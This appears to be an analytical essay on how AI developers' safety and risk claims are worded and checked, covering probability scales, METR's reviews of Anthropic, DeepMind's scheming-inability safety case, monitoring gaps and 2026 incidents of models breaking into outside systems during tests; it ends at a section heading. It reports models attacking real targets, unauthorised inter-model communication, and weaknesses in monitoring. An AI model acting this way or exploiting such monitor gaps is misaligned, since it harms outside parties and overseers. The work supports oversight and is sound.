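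The same word for likelihood can mean very different things in different fields. An intelligence analyst who calls an event "remote" means a chance of at least 1 in 100, while an aircraft engineer means at most 1 in 100,000 per hour of flight. Readers of a risk report therefore can't assume that such words have a standard meaning among experts.

The choice of scale matters a great deal when reading Anthropic's August report. Claim 3 of its argument is that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations, unnoticed by the company, is "very unlikely". Claim 6 is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". On the US intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means at least 5%. "Likely" means 55–80%, so if "somewhat likely" is no stronger, there is at least a 20% chance that the harm would not be mitigated. Multiplying the two gives at least 1%, before allowing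 for how much harm such a model would do. Few people would call a 1% chance of unmitigated catastrophe "very low". Anthropic presumably means something much smaller by "very unlikely", or expects such a model to do little harm, but readers can't tell which from the wording.

Aviation's scale is the most useful precedent because it deals with rare disasters and regulators derived it from an accident rate. According to European guidance on the design rules, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. To keep the total at the same level, each one may happen at most once in a billion hours. A critic can dispute any step, for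 instance by arguing that a modern aircraft has 1,000 such failures.

No manufacturer can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours by flying, since a billion hours would take a single aircraft more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components, and AI developers have nothing comparable for misalignment. Developers could still define terms such as "very low" and admit that their evidence does not establish that the risk is that small.

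Copying the intelligence or climate scale would help less. Each was designed for questions where a difference between 10% and 30% matters, and neither distinguishes between probabilities below 1%. For a catastrophe that could kill millions, 1 in 200 and 1 in a million call for very different responses, but both are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale. These scales also cover only probability, so a developer that used one to rate a risk would have to define severity separately.

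Both scales have one rule worth borrowing, which is to treat an event's likelihood separately from the analyst's confidence. Under Directive 203, analysts should not put the two in the same sentence. Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", combines them. It could mean that the probability is small but Anthropic isn't sure how small, which shouldn't worry a reader much, or that Anthropic's best guess is small but the true probability could well be large.

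Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets" as opposed to "mathematicians", resisted his scale because they thought numbers would give readers a false impression of precision. The objection is partly valid for risks that nobody has measured, but a range can be as wide as the evidence requires. "Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 a year" would honestly express deep uncertainty and still exclude a risk of 1 in 10.

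### How readers interpret the words

Experiments have found similar disagreement among people other than Kent's colleagues. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the former CIA officer Richards Heuer describes a test with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. They read sentences that were identical except for the expression of probability, and gave a percentage for each. They largely agreed on "better than even", but their answers for most other phrases varied widely.

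In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries interpret the IPCC's probability terms. People placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they overestimated the probabilities meant by terms like "very unlikely". If readers treat "very low" the same way, vague wording could make a developer's models seem more dangerous than the developer believes they are.

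The probability people infer from a phrase also depends on the event it describes. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is more severe. A reader might therefore take "unlikely" to mean a higher chance for a pandemic than for a power cut. But people also assign a lower probability when they think the event is rare, which would lower their estimate for an unprecedented catastrophe. None of these experiments tested "low risk" in a report on AI, so it is uncertain whether readers of such reports overestimate or underestimate the risk, and by how much.

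Readers can still misinterpret a rating when its scale is published. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the terms of Directive 203. Without any guidance, people's interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time. Links to the scale and pop-up explanations made little difference. Putting the numbers in brackets right after the words raised this to 66%. A definition of "very low" in an appendix would probably help careful reviewers but few other readers.

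### METR's agreement with Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's sabotage and misalignment assessments three times. These reviews are the best outside check on the ratings, but because the ratings have no scale, it is hard to tell how closely the two organisations agree.

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which rated the risk "very low". The reviewers agreed that the risk was "low" but disagreed with Anthropic about misaligned reasoning that is "instinctual" and goes undetected.

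METR put the risk one level higher than Anthropic did if "low" and "very low" are separate levels, but the two may have agreed completely if "low" includes "very low". Ten months later, Anthropic reported a change from "very low" to "low" as a rise in risk.

In the second review, from March 2026, METR (2026) examined two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, one that Anthropic published on February 11 and a revision that METR received on March 3. The reviewers thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but they wanted more analysis in places. The full review (METR, 2026) also draws on METR's own estimate of how long a software task Opus 4.6 can complete, preliminary results from several unreleased tests, and METR's impressions of how readily recent Claude models cheat. METR did not make the task-length measurements specifically for the review. Independent data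 makes a reviewer's opinion more valuable because mistakes in Anthropic's tests won't necessarily affect it.

The third review, of the misalignment section in the August report, had a narrower basis. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight", and they expect different terms for future work with Anthropic. They accepted the "low" rating mainly because of the models' limited abilities, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

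The published details gave some reason for concern. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models in two stages. An automated first stage flags suspicious actions, and a second stage removes false alarms. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it discarded most of the real problems. A METR staff member who tried to defeat the monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

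METR has also assessed the rating separately from its support in its reviews of the sections on automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August rating of "low".

Agreement on the label "low" rules out some disagreements, since a reviewer who put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 10% would hardly have endorsed it. But Anthropic and METR could both sincerely use the word if Anthropic had 1 in 100,000 in mind and METR had 1 in 500, which is 200 times as high. Kent's colleagues had all approved "a serious possibility" while meaning anything from 20% to 80%. Anthropic and its reviewers could check whether they agree by each writing down a yearly probability before seeing the other's.

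Anthropic concedes that many of its claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities, so its case, like METR's, partly depends on limits to what the models can do. But Anthropic also relies on its alignment assessments and monitoring, which METR found much less convincing. If the next model is considerably more capable and does equally well in those assessments, METR would lose its main reason for agreeing with Anthropic's rating, even though Anthropic could reasonably repeat it.

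## Which system, setting and harm a claim covers

In a May 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Researchers call this an inability argument. Like METR's argument, it relies on the limits of a model's abilities, so it avoids the harder task of showing that the model's aims are good.

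DeepMind's argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in) and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic could challenge it by describing a way to cause severe harm without one of the abilities, or by showing that the model has both. The argument still holds if DeepMind is wrong about only one of the abilities. If DeepMind were 90% sure that the model lacked stealth, and independently 90% sure that it lacked awareness, it could be 99% sure that at least one was missing. But if the model deliberately did badly on both sets of tests, both judgements would be wrong for the same reason.

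Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside the company and could not establish exactly what DeepMind was claiming. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They found the argument "unusually explicit" about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of the objections that might defeat it. They also praised DeepMind for releasing the tests, and attributed the gaps they found to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

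### Two readings of one claim

The top-level claim in the safety case's main diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The diagram identifies the model and its deployment only by the placeholders X and Y. The abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". The diagram's claim covers severe harm of any kind, but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. The table shows how much two readings can differ.

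| Part of the claim | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| System | The language model alone | The model with its tools, memory, guardrails and the software that lets it act in many steps |
| Internal deployment | Use within Google DeepMind | Use across Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
| Route to harm | Scheming | Anything a misaligned model might do |
| Period | Gemini 2.5 Pro as tested | Also its "immediate successors" within four months |

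DeepMind explained the intended claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. As Barrett and colleagues understand it, DeepMind worded the diagram broadly on purpose because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This explanation makes the claim coherent, but the conclusion then depends on oversight that the safety case barely describes. Readers don't learn which teams would use the model, for what, or who would check its work.

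The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show exceptional stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. The tests examined the language model, which is only one of 11 components in the reviewers' sketch of a deployed system. The others include stored memory, access rules, monitors and the people who can intervene, and they can change what the model can do. For example, a model that seems to know little about its situation in a short test might learn a great deal from documents it retrieves in real use.

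The four-month period has a similar problem, because DeepMind did not tie it to anything measurable, such as a limit on how much a successor's test scores could rise. The company also has commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities that the argument relies on models lacking. An agent that understands its circumstances and plans well is more useful, but also better able to scheme.

DeepMind had also claimed that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers disputed this claim with two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to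 the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, whereas its claim was about sabotage. This reply is weak, because a saboteur could repeat the CrowdStrike outage by getting just one bad change past ordinary checks. But it shows again that the claim's scope matters.

DeepMind's safety case leaves the deployment as a placeholder, which is understandable if it was only a research exercise. The reviewers could not tell whether it was one, but DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, which suggests that it had some bearing on a real release.

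### How much harm is "severe" or "catastrophic"

DeepMind's safety case does not define "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper, from April 2025, describes it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society agrees on a threshold, DeepMind must specify the scale of harm its argument covers. They needed a threshold to review the safety case, so they set their own: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

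Readers could also use this number to check the reviewers' two counterexamples. The CrowdStrike outage was severe by the reviewers' own definition, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the amount needed to qualify. The Knight Capital case still illustrates how quickly a single change can do damage.

DeepMind's reluctance to set the threshold alone is reasonable, since its choice would affect what it had to prove. But it could have chosen a provisional figure and invited others to dispute it. Instead, it firmly excluded one category, harm that happens regularly. Its example is a self-driving car crash, because human drivers already have fatal crashes all the time. Taken literally, this rule would mean that devastating attacks on power grids stopped being severe once they became common. A better reason to exclude crashes is that each one is small in scale.

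In February, Anthropic wrote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and not as any statute defines it. Its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic handles legal definitions with specific thresholds in separate compliance documents, so those thresholds may not apply to the ratings in its risk reports.

| Source | Term | Meaning |
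|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Severe harm | Significant harm to humanity, with no exact threshold |
| Barrett and colleagues | Severe harm | Over $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from one incident |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats |

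Suppose a cyber attack killed 500 people and cost $50 billion. It would easily count as severe for the reviewers, but it would fall short of OpenAI's definition. It probably wouldn't be a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense either, though that is debatable. A company could therefore still claim that catastrophic risk is low after an attack that most people would call a disaster.

Anthropic's August *Anthropic Risk Report* adds another meaning of "severe", which covers misalignment that could contribute to one of the company's eight priority threat pathways. These include tampering with safety research, planting backdoors in code, escaping to run on outside computers, and undermining other AI developers or major governments. A harm that isn't on the list doesn't count as severe, however large it is, so the argument needs the list to be complete. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is meant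 to establish that it is. Mowshowitz rejects this claim. The pathways a company has already thought about and prepared for are unrepresentative of the ones it hasn't, so showing that it can handle these eight gives only limited reassurance about the rest.

The August argument also leaves out honest mistakes, such as sloppy code. Whether an event counts can then depend on what the model was trying to do, which may be unknown. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, describes a case in which an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because its monitoring did not cover the agent. The incident could be an honest mistake, which the misalignment claim excludes, or a sign of misalignment.

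### Cyber claims at three companies

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attack concerns what a model can do, regardless of where it does it. A model that independently broke into many well-defended critical systems would meet the threshold even if it did so in a test. "Many" and "well-defended" leave some room for argument, but breaking into a single company with ordinary defences clearly wouldn't be enough. Axios reported in August that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of this threshold. OpenAI now rates both that model and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical.

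Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets early-warning levels, or alert thresholds, below them. As Barrett and colleagues describe the system in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the Critical Capability Level.

This gives a claim an expiry date, but it works only if the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is larger than the progress models make between tests. Suppose a score of 80% on some cyber test marks the dangerous level and new models gain five points a month. With tests every four months, the alert threshold can be no higher than 60%. If the rate of progress doubles, the threshold has to fall to 40%, and a model that scored 55% would then be above it. To check a claim based on an alert threshold,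 readers therefore need to know the testing interval and the rate of progress the company assumed.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses cybersecurity under misuse, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Misuse normally involves a person with bad intentions, so a conclusion about misuse would not obviously cover a model that launched a cyberattack without being asked, even if the attack required the same skills.

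Anthropic's risk reports contain no top-level claim about cyber attack. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that the August report's list of threat models is not exhaustive. ai.rud.is points out that cyber attack has no chapter, rating or threshold of its own, but calls it the "single heaviest driver of change in the whole document".

In February, Anthropic set out its criteria for choosing threat models. It looks for high potential damage, high likelihood and a clear role for AI. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change this. It also favours threats that give little early warning, because prevention matters most for these. These criteria could justify leaving out cyber attacks, which have so far done far less damage than pandemics. But OpenAI treats cyber attack as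 one of its main dangers, and the exception for threats that AI might change seems to cover cyber attacks, given that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

Anthropic publishes evidence about cyber attacks elsewhere. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and covers seven areas of harm, including cyber operations. The company chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common such misuse is. Only one case, of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), involved the Fable or Mythos models, so the cases are weak evidence about the risk from Anthropic's most capable systems.

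A narrow claim can still be good if its limits are clear. Anthropic says its protections against theft of model weights are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. As ai.rud.is notes, the company explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws. The exclusion is large because states have strong reasons to steal the weights. But readers can tell in advance that a theft by criminals would count against the claim, while a theft by a capable state would not.

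### "No risk of novel Cyberattack"

Researchers at GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute tried to write a cyber claim systematically in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They start with ways a model might contribute to an attack. For each one, a developer chooses stand-in tasks, specifies how to test the model on them, and links the results to the conclusion. The resulting safety case states an argument that system cards often leave readers to infer.

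The template's top-level claim, that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, rests on two subclaims. One is that the system would not help threat actors with conventional cyber attacks "in any realistic setting", even without safeguards. The other is that it "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack".

"Novel" here could mean at least three things: that an attack exploits a flaw nobody knew about, that it uses a new technique, or that it uses familiar techniques on an unprecedented scale. If a model found 1,000 unknown flaws, all of a well-understood type, its attacks would be novel in the first sense but not the second. OpenAI's Critical threshold avoids this confusion by naming unknown flaws and new kinds of attack separately. Anthropic's conclusion about "novel offensive capabilities" in Claude Opus 5.5 is ambiguous in the same way.

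The most damaging attack may not be novel in either of the first two senses. A model that sent ordinary fraudulent emails to ten million people, each written for its recipient, would use no unknown flaw and no new technique. A new technique also becomes conventional once somebody publishes it, so the same ability in the same model moves from one subclaim to the other.

Both subclaims could also be true while the top-level claim is false. Suppose a model breaks into a company on its own initiative, using well-known methods. It hasn't helped a threat actor, because there was none, and the attack isn't novel in the usual sense. Defining any attack without a human attacker as novel might close this gap, but few readers would understand the word that way.

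Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for connecting the claim about novel attacks to evidence with no argument in between. A list of test tasks that a model failed can't show that it poses no risk of novel attacks unless somebody explains why those tasks represent attacks that nobody has yet seen.

"No risk" is also a much stronger claim than developers need. In the 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues treat the belief that a deployed system is safe as a function of two probabilities:

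P(safe) = f(P_claim, P_confidence)

P_claim is the probability of safety that the claim asserts, and P_confidence is how confident a reader should be in the argument for it. Barrett and colleagues don't specify how to combine the two. Multiplying them is a cautious choice, because it assumes that harm is certain if the argument fails. A claim of "no risk" sets P_claim at 100%, but if the argument deserves only 60% confidence, the product is 60%. A claim that the chance of serious harm is at most 1% sets P_claim at 99%, and if the argument deserves 95% confidence, the product is about 94%. The weaker claim gives a reader more reason to feel safe, because the developer can support it better.

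### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests. These incidents can contradict a published safety claim only if the claim covered the models involved, the test environment and the kind of harm that occurred.

OpenAI's incident centred on an internal research model. The company's conclusion that GPT-5.6's safeguards were sufficient covered other models and their protections, so it didn't apply to the incident. The break-in was relevant to whether OpenAI's models were approaching the Critical threshold, which applies in any setting, but one break-in couldn't show that a model had met it. OpenAI's later safeguards also restricted its own staff's use of GPT-6 Astra, so a break-in during an internal test would now count as a failure of the safeguards the company relies on.

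Anthropic's February report had a wider scope. The company described it as an assessment of its "activities as a whole", which should include testing. But Anthropic defined sabotage there as tampering with the organisation in which the model was working. That definition excludes an attack on an unrelated company, so the incidents did not contradict the "very low" rating.

By comparison, Anthropic couldn't reasonably say that the gap in its weapons filters fell outside its claim, and it changed its February rating. Constantin reports Anthropic's admission that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". But these platforms were among Anthropic's activities, and weapons were among the harms it rated.

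By August, the relevant claim concerned misalignment and excluded honest mistakes. In a letter to Anthropic about the incidents, US congressman Casar (2026) quotes the company's account of one, in which Claude Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The model may have made an honest mistake about where it was, or it may have been rationalising what it was already doing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it does not believe that the incidents were "operational issues alone", which suggests that it doesn't regard them as simple mistakes. Even so, an attack on an unrelated company isn't one of the eight priority pathways, so the incidents would not count as severe misalignment under the August definitions.

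The incidents did more damage to the claims that support the rating. Anthropic's argument relies partly on its ability to notice serious misbehaviour. According to Casar, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, until Anthropic reviewed its test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure.

The scope of the monitoring helps explain the failure. Anthropic checks different kinds of internal traffic at different rates, and ai.rud.is reports that all the cyber incidents happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor samples each model call independently, it would have only about an 18% chance of checking any of the calls in a 100-call incident. It would be true to say that Anthropic monitors its internal traffic, but this would greatly overstate the chance of catching a problem in a test.

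Anthropic could point to a different statement in its February report, that it expected affected users to tell it about "a significant fraction of highly-consequential incidents" even where it wasn't monitoring. Three months of silence after the April incident seems to count against this. But the statement was about models in ordinary use, and Anthropic could also deny that the incident was highly consequential. OpenAI's failure was different. Casar writes that one of its teams had noticed the models' unauthorised communication in late May, but that nobody escalated it. This would fit a claim that staff would notice such behaviour, but contradict a claim that the company would act on it.

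Anthropic also told Casar that its production safeguards "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". The tests ran without those safeguards, so the incidents don't show whether this is true. Casar objects that nobody outside the company can evaluate the assurance while Anthropic withholds the logs. He also asked which models, period and types of test the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed covered, and says he did not get a full answer. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to reach an outside system, the rate among the rest could be far higher.

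In a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real targets, according to ai.rud.is. The testers had removed Mythos 5's normal safeguards, disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, and deliberately allowed internet access. The results are strong evidence of what the models can do and are inclined to do when unrestricted. They don't refute OpenAI's claim that its safeguards are sufficient, because some of those safeguards were off.

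DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the hardest of these claims to check against a break-in during a test. It covers "internal deployment", which may or may not include testing. If it does, a misaligned model that did severe enough damage to an outside company could contradict the claim. If it doesn't, even a billion-dollar attack would fall outside the claim. In April 2026, three months before the first disclosures, Barrett and colleagues listed test environments with overly broad permissions among the places where a model might start to cause severe harm. Anthropic has since paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models while it improved containment, so it now treats testing as a source of risk.

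## Whether any evaluation result could count against the claim

A safety claim's definitions may exclude an incident that would otherwise count against it, as they did with most of the 2026 break-ins. But even if a claim covers the right model and the right harm, no test result can count against it if its author would keep it regardless of the result.

A claim is checkable if its author has said in advance what obtainable result would lead them to withdraw it. The result has to be obtainable because a claim that only a catastrophe could refute is of little use to anyone trying to prevent one. The author has to name the result in advance because someone with a reason to defend a vague claim can nearly always reconcile it with a result they have already seen.

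The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Claims about risk can't strictly meet this standard, because an event rated improbable can still happen. Popper proposed that researchers decide in advance which very improbable results to treat as refutations. A developer could likewise commit to withdrawing a rating of "low" if a model passed a certain test, even though passing wouldn't prove that the risk was high.

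In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed an error in the claim if there had been one. A smoke alarm without a battery stays silent whether or not there is a fire, so its silence is no evidence that a house isn't on fire.

### How much a verdict tells its readers

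What readers learn from a verdict depends on how much more likely the developer is to write "low risk" about a harmless model than about a dangerous one. Statisticians call this quotient the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P("low risk" | harmless) / P("low risk" | dangerous)

If the ratio is 1, the verdict shouldn't change anybody's mind.

In an invented example, a reader initially thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer runs a test on which 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would score above a threshold. The table shows how likely the reader should think it is that the model is dangerous after learning any one of four things.

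| What the reader learns | Chance if harmless | Chance if dangerous | Likelihood ratio | New estimate that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score was below the threshold | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 2.4% |
| The score was above the threshold | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 47% |
| "Low risk", from a developer that always writes this | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| "Low risk", from a developer that explains away nine in ten high scores | 99% | 92% | 1.08 | 9.4% |

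The test is quite informative, but readers learn almost nothing from the verdicts in the last two rows. The developer in the last row may be sincere, because more than half of the models that score above the threshold in this example are harmless, so an innocent explanation for a high score is often correct. But if the developer finds such an explanation for nine out of ten high scores, readers would do much better to ignore its verdict and ask for the score.

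A developer may have rated all its models "low" risk because they were all harmless, so a long run of such ratings does not prove that it would give the same rating whatever the results. Its response when a result fell on the wrong side of a threshold it had set is more revealing.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the 0.6 threshold

Anthropic got a result that could count against a safety claim in February 2026, when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, especially in AI. One internal test suite contained scaled-down versions of its staff's research projects. The suite's designer had set a rule-out threshold of 0.6, judging that a model scoring below it could not match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

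Anthropic still rated the risk "very low", which is consistent with using 0.6 as a rule-out threshold. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, but a score above it didn't show that the model could, just as passing an arithmetic test doesn't show that someone is a competent engineer. The margin of 0.013 could also easily be chance.

Still, if the model had scored 0.587, as far below the threshold as its actual score was above it, Anthropic would presumably have counted this as evidence that the model lacked the ability. If low scores support that conclusion and high scores don't count against it, the test can never weaken it. To use such a test fairly, a developer has to become less confident in the conclusion when the model scores above the threshold, or find other evidence about as strong to offset the score.

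Anthropic had four other pieces of evidence. Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most tasks in a second internal suite, in which models improve machine-learning code. On the hard part of a public software engineering test, it solved about 21 of 45 problems on average, but Anthropic gave no threshold for this result. Anthropic's early attempt to measure the pace of its own progress suggested steady improvement, but the company had "low confidence" in it. The remaining evidence was a survey of 16 technical staff.

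Anthropic reported that none of the survey's 16 respondents thought Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work in many steps). They said the model couldn't manage ambiguous tasks lasting a week and lacked the context to set priorities, which are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a researcher. But they also estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

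### METR's review of the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the most detailed examination of this case. METR concluded that the survey provided little information about the level of risk.

The biggest problem was the scale, where the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 staff had seen a 40% chance that the model could replace junior researchers within three months, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. A chance that high is hard to reconcile with a "very low" risk from automated research, but the survey could not have revealed it.

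Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the 11 whose answers implied less risk, so the follow-up could only move the total toward lower risk. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

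One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. Fifteen people had said the chance was below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text and dropped the objection from an updated version.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the crucial question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR called both the wording and the small sample minor issues. It was more worried that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, as it had found in randomised trials with software developers.

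METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain whether this was enough to make the risk low. Even without full automation, progress could speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

METR ultimately agreed that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

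METR's evidence was better because its tests could more easily have contradicted the verdict, by showing that the model completed much longer tasks than expected. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence, since a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it. Still, thousands of users would probably have noticed an ability that 16 employees had missed. The verdict was probably right, but Anthropic published it before anyone had run a test that could easily have shown it was wrong.

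METR suggested adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage. With either change, the survey results could have counted against the verdict. If half the staff had put the chance at 1% or higher, Anthropic would have found it hard to write "very low".

Anthropic said that if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 lacked this capability, its risk reports would "need to be made more comprehensive". It did not say that its risk rating would go up. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic had been right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

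### What Anthropic did with the threshold

Two months later, Anthropic stopped using the 0.6 threshold in its verdicts. The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, on the same suite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 after a rerun, and Mythos Preview scored 0.65. Anthropic kept these scores only for comparison, because the models had passed nearly all the thresholds in its automated research tests. It stated that these tests no longer showed that models fell short.

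Anthropic ran another survey, of 18 staff. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. In February, the numbers had fallen after Anthropic talked to the respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen this time, but it didn't talk to them. It called the results "consistent with" the model not being a replacement.

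Compared with the first answers in February, these numbers are surprisingly low. Five of 16 people (31%) initially declined to call replacement by Opus 4.6 unlikely. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers significantly more capable, the share was at most five of 18 (28%). The questions may have differed slightly and the samples are tiny, but a survey that gives much the same result for two models with such different capabilities probably can't be used to distinguish a model that falls short from one that doesn't.

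Anthropic also introduced a more promising measure, which combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score and compared how fast its best models had improved recently with how fast they had improved before. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is reached when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. If the score showed no acceleration, Anthropic could be fairly sure that AI wasn't causing one, but if it did, the company would have to investigate the cause.

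The score showed that improvement had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where Anthropic divided the earlier period from the later one. Anthropic investigated and gave four reasons why AI had not doubled the pace of progress:

- The staff responsible for the main advances said in interviews that AI had given them no significant help.
- The acceleration happened before Mythos Preview was available, so any help must have come from earlier models.
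- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so progress speeds up by much less.
- Early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself turned out to be exaggerated.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admits they are the hardest to substantiate in public because the advances are secret. It gave external reviewers more detail.

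The argument about timing is true, but it means that a measure of past progress can never count against a new model on the day of its release, because it can only be evidence against the earlier models that helped build it. The measure could count against the verdict later, if Anthropic went back and checked.

The productivity argument is the easiest for outsiders to examine because it contains numbers. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than fourfold, so roughly 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, this implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3, but with an exponent of 0.5 the same gain would double it. Anthropic did not publish its exponent, but critics can dispute the one its estimate implies.

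Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, with "less confidence than for any prior model". Its main reason was that staff used the model every day and the model did not seem close to replacing them. This was a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes these determinations, and Anthropic conceded that the basis for it was hard to make clear to outsiders. It published examples of the model's failures, including one session in which the model reran identical code about 160 times, mostly to get a luckier measurement.

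Evidence could count against such a judgement. The officer could have decided the other way, and examples of failure would be hard to collect for a model that could replace senior researchers. But outsiders can't tell how few failures would have changed the verdict. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was likewise "not close to substituting" for its researchers.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

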